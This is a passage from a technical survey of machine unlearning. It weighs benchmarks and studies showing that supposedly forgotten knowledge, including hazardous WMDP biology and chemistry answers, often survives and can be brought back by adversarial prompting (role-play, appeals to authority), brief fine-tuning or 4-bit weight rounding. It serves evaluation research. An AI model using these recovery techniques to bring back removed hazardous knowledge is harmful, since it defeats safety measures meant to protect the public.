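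The input determines the coefficients a, and the vectors v are rows of a weight matrix. PISCES analyzes these vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a layer's output as a combination of many features, some of which people can interpret. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that most strongly raise or lower the probability of words about the subject, and check them by hand.
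2. Measure how strongly each stored vector contains each of these features, and select the vectors that contain a lot of one.
3. Set the feature to a negative value in those vectors.
4. Turn the result back into ordinary vectors and write them over the old ones.

Unlike a run-time eraser, the edit is part of the weights. It offers no guarantee like linear guardedness, and it can only target knowledge that the autoencoder has captured as a feature. It worked well for baseball and golf, where the features were clear, and less well for uranium.

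Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 subjects, with 50 questions about each. In a relearning test, they then fine-tuned the edited model on text about the subject, excluding passages that answered the questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Method | Gemma 2B, after erasure | Gemma 2B, after relearning | Gemma 2B, similar subjects | Llama 8B, after erasure | Llama 8B, after relearning |
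|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 40.1 | 73.6 | 102.3 |

ELM and RMU fine-tune the model, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts. On Gemma, ELM came second to PISCES at erasing the answers, but accuracy returned to 85.4% after relearning, compared with 51.5% for PISCES. MEMIT resisted relearning on Gemma about as well as PISCES, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell to 57% of the original, compared with 97% for PISCES. MEMIT's slow relearning may therefore be partly due to damage to the model.

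PISCES still left much of the knowledge in place. Relearning restored about 43% of the accuracy that PISCES had removed in Gemma, and about 63% in Llama. If the filter kept the answers out of the fine-tuning text, most of what came back was probably still in the weights after the edit. PISCES may have missed this knowledge because it edits only the MLP layers, and the attention layers may store facts too.

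### Combining projection with gradient steps

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, aim to remove hazardous knowledge by combining a projection of the weights with gradient-based forgetting. They test for this knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their method, LOCUS, first pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic.

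LOCUS swaps representations between the two questions to find where the model handles the hazardous part. A component matters if inserting the harmless question's representation there makes the model do worse on the hazardous question, and the opposite swap has the opposite effect. The search narrows from layers to blocks to single weight matrices. In Qwen3-8B, a fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, so the knowledge is concentrated but not confined to one place.

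For each selected matrix W, LOCUS collects the differences between paired inputs and finds the few directions in which they are largest. It removes from these directions any part that also matters for ordinary text, and calls the remaining directions Q. The new matrix is

W(I − λQQᵀ)

where λ sets the strength. This has the same form as a folded eraser, WP, but it need not achieve linear guardedness. If the hazardous and harmless questions differ partly along directions that ordinary text also uses, LOCUS deliberately keeps that part of the difference.

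Das and Roy acknowledge that the network may still produce the hazardous answers through other pathways after this projection. LOCUS therefore adds 100 gradient steps toward forgetting, which change only about 1% of the weights in the selected matrices. Before each step, it removes the part of the gradient that would most affect ordinary text.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS reduced average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Plain gradient ascent on the whole model reduced it to 39.8%. Das and Roy report that LOCUS preserved 95.8% of general performance and ascent 87.4%, although averaging the paper's individual benchmark results gives only about 79% for ascent. Leaving out the search for relevant components hurt the results more than leaving out either of the other stages.

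Further training restored the knowledge. Models treated with LOCUS started from about 40% accuracy and recovered more slowly than the others, which Das and Roy describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery."

None of these studies uses LEACE to delete particular training examples from a language model. Das and Roy cite it only as motivation, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish their aim from the removal of attributes such as gender. Doing so would require a concept label such as "belongs to the forget set." The eraser would then prevent a linear classifier from distinguishing the forgotten texts from others by their representations, at least on the data used to fit the eraser. But that guarantee would not stop the model from reciting the forgotten texts.

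## What tests of a model's answers show

Researchers usually score unlearning by asking the unlearned model questions and examining its answers or the probabilities it gives to certain answers. They report one score for forgetting and another for the abilities the model should have kept.

The simplest forgetting score is word overlap. A common version, ROUGE-L, takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the right answer, and divides its length by the length of the right answer. A model can score above zero without having learned the facts, because answers tend to repeat names and phrases from the question and some facts are easy to guess. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on questions about fictitious authors, and it scored 0.36 before training on them and 0.98 after. Unlearning therefore does not need to bring the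 score to zero, and an overlap score means little without the score of a model that never trained on the forget set.

### Forget quality on TOFU

TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, lets researchers compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. GPT-4 generated its 200 fictional authors from lists of attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs, so no existing model should contain information about them. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another only on the authors to keep. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and use the second as the retrained model.

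Forget quality compares the two copies as follows:

1. For each question about a forgotten author, take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form.
2. Divide the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the right one, after adjusting each for length. This is the truth ratio. If the right answer gets 0.5 and the wrong ones average 0.1, it is 0.2. A model with no preference has a ratio of about 1.
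3. Collect the ratios of both models and find the value at which the shares of ratios below it differ most.
4. Report the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution.

A high score is weaker evidence when the test uses fewer questions. With n questions, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the largest gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That minimum is 30 percentage points for two forgotten authors (40 questions) and just under 10 for 20 authors (400 questions). An unlearned model can therefore pass on the small forget set with a gap that would make it fail on the large one.

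Maini and colleagues found the same effect in their checks. A model with no unlearning scored 0.0005 on 40 questions and about 10⁻¹⁹ on 400. The pretrained Llama 2, which had not been trained on any of the authors, passed with 0.165 on 40 questions but failed with 0.003 on 400. It had nothing to forget, so a low score isn't always a sign of leftover knowledge. Llama 2 probably failed because it also lacked the training on the other 180 authors, which affects how a model rates answers of this kind.

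A score near 1 means that the test found almost no difference between two distributions of truth ratios. The answers to individual questions may still differ, because swapping the ratios between questions would not change the score. The weights may also be unchanged. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that only adds examples to the prompt, among them a wrong answer to the question being asked. For two authors, the method's forget quality was 0.405, well above the threshold, although the weights still contained everything the model had learned.

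Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that outputs gibberish can score well on forget quality, because it gives right and wrong answers about equally low probability. They therefore report forget quality together with general performance. None of their four simple methods, which included gradient ascent and gradient difference, reached a forget quality of 0.05 when used to remove two authors. On larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become unusable. When gradient difference was used to remove ten authors from Llama 2, word overlap fell most on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. This order fits the earlier finding that damage is worst on the examples most similar to the forgotten ones.

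### The six measures of MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their benchmark has six measures:

- **Verbatim recall:** how closely the model continues a forgotten passage.
- **Knowledge:** how well it answers questions about the forgotten text.
- **Privacy leakage:** whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data.
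- **Utility:** how well it answers questions about the retained text.
- **Scalability:** how utility changes as the forget set grows.
- **Sustainability:** how utility changes over successive removal requests.

The leakage measure uses the probabilities that a model gives to the least probable words of each text, which are higher if the model has trained on that text. Lee and colleagues compute the AUC, which is the probability that a random forgotten text scores lower on this measure than a random unseen one. On the news articles, the AUC was 0.47 for the retrained model and about zero for the original model. The leakage score is the percentage by which a model's AUC differs from the retrained model's. A large negative score means that the model still gives these words high probabilities in the forgotten texts, and a large positive score means that it gives them suspiciously low ones.

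| | Leakage, news | Utility, news | Leakage, books | Utility, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −99.8 | 55.2 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 108.1 | 27.3 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | −96.1 | 44.8 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 105.8 | 40.5 | −30.8 | 22.8 |

On the news articles, gradient difference unlearned too much. Its score of 108.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, so an outsider could identify the removed articles almost perfectly from the unusually low probability the model assigned them. This is the Streisand effect that Golatkar and colleagues warned about. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty unlearned too little and left nearly all of the original leakage. On the books, every version of ascent unlearned too little by this measure, even where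 verbatim recall had fallen to zero.

Plain ascent came closest to the right leakage score on the news articles, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything. A broken model assigns similarly low probabilities to all texts, so those probabilities reveal little about which texts it was trained on. (The paper's text gives an AUC above 0.7 for ascent, which is inconsistent with the score of 5.2.) Lee and colleagues checked utility after each pass over the forget set and stopped at the first pass where it fell below the retrained model's, so ascent's utility must have dropped from at least that level to zero within a single pass.

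For the last two measures, they enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and separately removed four sets of 0.8 million tokens each, one after another. Utility fell in both cases. Jang and colleagues had found that removing passages in successive groups did little harm, but their groups were far smaller.

### Membership inference and the most exposed examples

MUSE's leakage score is a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. After unlearning, the attacker has to decide whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never trained on it. If the unlearning were exact, the attacker could only guess.

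Many papers report that attackers do hardly better than that. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often because the attacks are weak. The usual attack applies one rule to all examples, although examples differ greatly in how hard they are to learn and to unlearn. Suppose a model's confidence on an easy photograph is 5 if it never saw the photograph and 4 if it unlearned it, while on a hard photograph the values are 1 if it never saw it and 2 if it unlearned it. The average confidence is 3 whether the model never saw the two photographs or unlearned them, so comparing averages reveals no difference. An attacker who knows both values for each photograph can always tell whether the model unlearned it or never saw it.

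Hayes and colleagues built an attack of this second kind, called U-LiRA. The attacker trains many models of the same type, some that unlearned the example and others that never saw it. For each group, the attacker fits a bell curve to the models' confidence scores on that example, then checks which curve makes the target model's score more likely.

To test this, the researchers trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the one-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time, which on its own would suggest that unlearning had nearly succeeded, but U-LiRA did significantly better. Some methods made certain forgotten images harder to detect and others easier. Two leading methods also left more than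 half of the images that nobody had asked to remove more exposed than before.

Random forget sets also hide part of the problem, because most examples in a typical dataset are hard to detect anyway. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary membership attack to find the most strongly memorized images, then tested its own attack, RULI, on those. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set. The last column is the share of unlearned images that the attacker identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen images. Guessing would identify 1%.

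| Forgotten images | Images attacked | AUC (%) | Identified at 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 56 | 7 |
| Memorized only | Memorized | 61 | 6 |
| Memorized and ordinary | Ordinary | 52 | 0 |
| Memorized and ordinary | Memorized | 76 | 23 |

Memorized images were most exposed when the forget set also contained ordinary ones, as real forget sets are likely to. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because each update follows the mean gradient of a batch, which may not be enough for the images that need the most unlearning. The figures come from a single training and unlearning run, so small differences between rows mean little. The attack also worked on text. After ascent-based unlearning of seven-word sequences from Wikipedia articles, it identified up to 54% of them at the same false-alarm rate.

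This difference would not have shown up in accuracy on the forget set. There, a competing method, SCRUB, differed from retraining by 7.5 points and ascent by 7.75, yet the attacker identified only 8.5% of SCRUB's memorized images.

These attacks need dozens or hundreds of extra models, so researchers seldom run them on large language models. They also assume that the attacker knows the training procedure. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the example-by-example attacks don't readily extend to measuring privacy across a whole population. It also describes a different attack, which compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning. Anyone who kept access to the old version could try it.

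### Adversarial questions

Most language-model benchmarks use plainly worded questions. Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether a model would give an answer again after unlearning if the question was asked differently. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. The forget quality of the two methods that change only the prompt fell almost to zero when the forget set grew to 20 authors. The researchers used the other four, which change the model's weights, in the adversarial test.

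The test used eight styles of prompt, such as role-play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, to ask the 40 questions about two authors the model was meant to forget. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recoveries (%) |
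|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5 |

AltPO lowers the probability of the right answer while training the model on plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's representations of the forgotten text. None of the four methods is plain gradient ascent, although NPO and SimNPO are derived from it, so the results are only indirect evidence about gradient ascent. The paper's summary reports forget quality above 0.91 together with recovery rates of up to 84.3%, but the 84.3% rate was for RMU. The three methods with high forget quality had recovery rates of 73% to 75%.

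A post on the study, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The study does not report a control in which the same attack is run on a model that never trained on the two authors. Such a model would also produce some "recoveries", so the size of the gap can't be determined without that control.

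Some answers can be guessed from the author's name, because GPT-4 was told to base each name in TOFU on the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. In one of the printed recoveries, the model states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and in another that he is male. The judge also makes mistakes. It gave 0.739 to a response that said the same author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. When a person checked ten responses, the automatic verdict was correct for seven. Two of the three errors were wrong answers counted as recoveries, and the third was a real recovery that was missed.

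The judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap. Llama 2's answers had an average overlap of 0.36 with TOFU's answers before it trained on them, so a model that hasn't trained on them may often pass a threshold of 0.2.

SimNPO would have closed only 17% of the distance between the original model and an untrained control if the control's recovery rate were 10%, but 73% if that rate were 70%. The paper also attributes the 87.5% to an "unprotected base model" without defining it. Presumably this is the model fine-tuned on TOFU. If it were the original Llama, which was never trained on the TOFU authors, the attack would not be measuring memory.

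Guessing cannot explain every response, though. After NPO, the model reproduced almost word for word a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped an author's style. A model that had never seen that sentence would not produce it, so at least some of the training text was still in the weights, even though the model had a forget quality of 0.919. We can't tell from the study how much text remained.

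Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The low rate does not mean that the facts are safer in other languages, because these questions had no adversarial framing and leaks were measured differently, as a word overlap above 0.3 with the reference answer. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with them and would count as forgotten.

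### Facts that follow from other facts

A question can also avoid naming its subject. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe a person by one fact and ask the model to choose another fact about the same person from a list. To answer, the model normally has to work out who the person is. They had two models, each with 8 billion weights, unlearn 300 question-answer pairs about Elon Musk, then tested them on questions the original models had answered correctly. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

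| | Overlap, direct questions | Unnamed questions, Musk (%) | Name appears in reasoning (%) | Questions about others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.311 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Gradient difference with KL penalty | 0.282 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.112 | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |

In about nine cases out of ten, the unlearned model still wrote Musk's name while reasoning about a description that didn't contain it. This is strong evidence that the link between the description and the person survived. In a separate check on 50 correctly answered questions, Maharjan and Liu told the model not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so the model evidently used the name to reach its answers.

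Only NPO clearly suppressed the direct answers about Musk. After ascent and gradient difference, word overlap on direct questions had barely fallen, so those models did not appear to have forgotten him. The researchers' phrase "illusion of forgetting" therefore does not fit ascent or gradient difference well. Much of the drop on the unnamed questions was general damage. After gradient difference, accuracy was only 5 points lower on Musk than on other people.

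Llama-3-8B seemed to forget more. After gradient ascent, its reasoning never contained the name, and its accuracy on the unnamed questions fell to 38.9%. But its accuracy on questions about other people also fell, to 48.4%, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.7 to 57.5.

For less famous people, the unlearned model never mentioned the person's name in its reasoning, yet its accuracy stayed between 60% and 90%. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model still associates the person's attributes directly with each other. Alternatively, the model may answer some questions by matching topics, without any memory of the person. Testing a model that had never read about these people would help decide between the two explanations.

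At NeurIPS 2025, Wei and colleagues presented a more systematic test of whether a forgotten fact can be inferred from what the unlearned model still knows. They represent the model's remaining knowledge around the fact as a knowledge graph, in which people and things are points and relations are links. A language model then judges whether the forgotten fact follows from this graph. They found that testing only the isolated fact overestimates forgetting.

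However, a model can sometimes infer a fact from retained knowledge, so producing that fact does not necessarily mean that unlearning failed. Suppose the forget set contains "Marta Lind lives in Oslo", and a retained article mentions that she walks to work at the Norwegian parliament. A model retrained without the first sentence could still conclude that she lives in Oslo. This is acceptable if the aim is to remove the influence of the sentence, but if the aim is to remove the fact itself, it is a failure, and the article has to be added to the forget set.

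Giving the same test to a model retrained without the forgotten data distinguishes knowledge that unlearning failed to remove from inference, because the retrained model's correct answers must come from retained data or guesswork. Nobody can retrain a large model without every text about Elon Musk, but retraining takes little compute on TOFU. Even without a retrained model, researchers could report recoveries separately for details that nothing else implies, such as an author's father being a florist, which can't be guessed from the author's name.

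## What retraining and internal inspection show

An unlearned model may retain information that its answers don't reveal. Relearning tests check for this by briefly fine-tuning the model, on the assumption that a model regains hidden knowledge faster than it learns new facts.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues with RMU, the method that disrupts a model's representations of the forgotten text. Unlearning lowered a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

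Many relearning tests are harder to interpret because they fine-tune on the forget set itself. If a model outputs "Oslo" again after 20 steps of training on the sentence about Marta Lind, it may have regained the old knowledge or learned the sentence afresh. We can't tell which from the number of steps unless we know how many a model without the knowledge would need.

A retrained model can provide that baseline, as in Mandal and Gottwald's tests on image generators, but one is seldom available for facts learned in pretraining.

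### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning the model on one group of forgotten facts, T, and testing it on another, V. No fact can be inferrable from the others, so that training on T can't teach the model the answers to V. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to answer such questions, training on T can reverse that tendency for both groups.

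They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

- **Years:** the dates of major events in the 20th century.
- **MMLU:** general knowledge questions, grouped into categories that share little information.
- **WMDP:** questions about hazardous knowledge, without those that test skills or repeat the same fact.
- **Random birthdays:** invented people with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

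Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts, four for T and one for V. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two different choices of V, which gives a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later fine-tuning and testing.

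The main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. With four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model scored 70.4% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained about 83% of the original's accuracy above chance.

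The retain loss might have kept the methods from removing more, so Deeb and Roger made the unlearning stronger. On the dates of events, they applied RMU until accuracy on retained questions had dropped to 25%, and fine-tuning on T still restored much of the forgotten knowledge. The same often happened with plain gradient ascent, which has no retain loss.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge that is known to be present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Fine-tuning on T quickly raised that accuracy to 83%.

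A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might leave the facts in V hidden. Neither the test nor the definition of removal it is based on covers skills such as programming.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

For the random birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on T a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its accuracy on V was at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so a rate just under 35% is close to what complete removal would give.

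Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. But they tried only one such dataset, and the birthdays differ from pretraining facts in other ways. The date of a major event probably appears in many pretraining documents, worded differently and linked to other facts.

The exception matters because in both TOFU and MUSE, the model learns its forget set through fine-tuning. A method could do well on them by reversing a shallow change and still fail on facts from pretraining, which most deletion requests and safety concerns involve. In the test of PISCES, where the subjects came from pretraining, fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy.

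Facts learned through fine-tuning can also return after unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB to make Llama 2 forget ten TOFU authors. They then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning on two kinds of data. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

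The second set contained only questions about other authors, but with every unlearning method, retraining on it recovered more names than retraining on the first set, whose answers included the names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered no names, while retraining on the second recovered some within a few updates. Questions about other authors can't have taught the model a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the weights must still have contained it.

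Yoon and colleagues found that the model represented questions of the same form similarly, and that training on them changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten names. A likely explanation is that unlearning had mainly suppressed answers to questions of that form. When the team paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, fine-tuning restored less of the forgotten information.

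### When the test adds information

Fine-tuning a model on some facts can help it answer test questions about others. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover. Fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the held-out ones. They attribute the gain to regularities in the dataset, but some of it could also come from practice with the question format.

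They recommend that researchers put as little new information as possible into a model when testing it, and state how much they allow. Deeb and Roger's control meets this objection for the random birthdays, but they have no such control for the other datasets, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about the 20th century. Some of the recovered accuracy on dates may therefore come from a general sense of when an event could have happened.

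Feng and colleagues also show that recovery depends on how the test scores answers. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions when the test used the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when it used the probabilities of the answers' wording. The gap was clearest for NPO. They call such evaluations inconclusive, but that seems too strong for the positive results. If a model picks the right letters for facts that the fine-tuning did not cover, and a control rules out new learning, the information was still in the weights after unlearning. Failure to regain accuracy in one format is much weaker evidence that the information was removed.

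### Relearning a class without real images

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, retrain image classifiers without real examples of the forgotten class. They freeze the layers that compute the representation and retrain only the last, linear layer, using random vectors instead of images. They label some of the vectors as the forgotten class, choosing ones that the classifier had assigned to other classes with low confidence. Then they test the classifier on real images.

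The table gives average accuracy (in percent) on the forgotten class before and after this step. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 0.0 → 32.7 | 0.0 → 46.7 | 0.0 → 39.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.5 → 56.8 | 1.4 → 64.9 | 0.4 → 33.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 23.1 | 0.2 → 69.3 | 1.2 → 30.6 |
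| Bad Teacher | 1.1 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 97.1 | 3.4 → 44.2 |

Although the network was retrained without the forgotten class, it still came to recognize about a third of that class's images on CIFAR-10. Features learned for other classes evidently help to separate an unfamiliar one. An unlearned network therefore shows evidence of retaining something of the forgotten class only if its recovery exceeds the retrained network's.

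By that standard, gradient ascent left some information behind on the first two datasets but not, on average, on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the network unlearned with gradient difference recovered less than the retrained network, which may be a sign of damage. Its accuracy on the other classes was 88.6%, compared with 95.2% for the retrained network.

*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study of models that write code, lacks this kind of baseline. It tests four ways of making a model forget outdated functions in software libraries, including gradient ascent with a retain loss. After each of them, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage as well as they had in the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning also made the models write the outdated code again, in two model families and two libraries.

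These results are consistent with suppression, but neither is conclusive by itself. A probe might separate old from new usage by the wording of the code, even in a model that had never learned the outdated functions. Fine-tuning might have taught those functions again.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. The simplest version rounds every weight to a multiple of a fixed step:

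Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights can bring back forgotten text. At full precision, models unlearned with a retain loss or KL penalty kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed it little.

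This result avoids the problem of injected information because the rounded weights are calculated from the unlearned weights alone, without training data. They can't contain more about the forgotten text than the unlearned weights did. If the rounded model can recite a passage, unlearning suppressed the passage without removing it.

This happens because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. Researchers use small learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. After gradient difference, *QUAIL* (2026) found an average change of about 0.00003 per weight, and over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before. Rounding therefore largely reverses the unlearning, along with any damage it did. In the news test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gradient difference had reduced the score on retained articles to 34.2. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 47.7, close to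 the rounded original model's 48.2.

The share of unchanged weights doesn't fully explain the effect. *QUAIL* also found that 98% to 100% of weights were unchanged at 8 bits, where forgetting usually persists. If a thousand weights each rise by a thousandth of a step, about one of them crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a whole step, so the total change is on average about the same as without rounding. At 4 bits the steps are 16 times as large, so the few weights that change reproduce the update much less accurately.

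Later work has not always reproduced the recovery. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same methods on the same benchmark. The table shows verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books at full precision and after rounding to 4 bits.

| | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Abitante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 99.7 → 94.8 |
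| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 13.0 → 13.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 54.6 → 41.2 |

Abitante and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the rounding explanation, but recall scores in their runs mostly fell or stayed the same. Where NPO with a retain loss had removed little, rounding had little to restore. That doesn't explain why recall stayed at zero after rounding for gradient difference and ascent with a KL penalty. Perhaps the weights moved further in those runs, since the two groups chose their settings separately. Recall after plain ascent stayed at zero for both groups because the method had destroyed the model.

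One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Abitante and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which tolerates higher learning rates, and merged the result into the weights before rounding. When they unlearned the books with gradient ascent and a KL penalty, both the recall score and the score for answers stayed near zero after rounding to 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) instead concentrates the changes in selected layers, so that more weights cross a rounding boundary.

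Larger changes can also do more harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried higher learning rates on the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. With gradient difference, recall of the books stayed at zero after the weights were rounded, but accuracy on a test of truthfulness had already dropped from 35.1% to 0.2% before rounding.

With other recent methods, the forgetting mostly survives rounding to 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's representations, shows no consistent recovery of the forgotten material. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for answers about forgotten news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the rounded retrained model's 35.4. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods on TOFU and found that gradient difference forgot best at full precision but was the most fragile at 4 bits.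 That comparison used a single random seed. It also rounded only the added low-rank matrices, so it tests a somewhat different effect.

Surviving rounding doesn't prove removal, because a large change that suppresses an answer survives as well as one that removes it.

### Suppression and LEACE in the same network

In a very small network, researchers can trace each piece of information directly. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used one to compare LEACE with suppression of an output. Its input x is a list of 16 numbers, called features. Each is zero 90% of the time and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses them into a representation h of four numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct all 16:

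h = Ex

output = ReLU(Uh + b)

With 16 features in four dimensions, some have to share directions. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so together they contribute

e(x_B − x_A)

to the representation, where e is B's direction. A linear edit that deletes this direction deletes both features.

The table shows averages over 30 networks. Detection is the AUROC for telling inputs that contain B from inputs that don't, using the network's output for B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The last column is the mean squared error in reconstructing A.

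| | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Training to suppress B's output | 0.504 | 0.020 |

LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A. This is consistent with its theorem, which limits the average change to the representation but guarantees nothing about any other feature.

If the two directions are close but not identical or opposite, an oblique edit can delete B and leave A intact, but it stretches other vectors. If the cosine between the directions is ρ, the edit stretches some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

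Samanta and colleagues imposed the opposite directions in this experiment, but training can also produce them. When networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if the two features occurred independently, and in 48% if they never occurred together.

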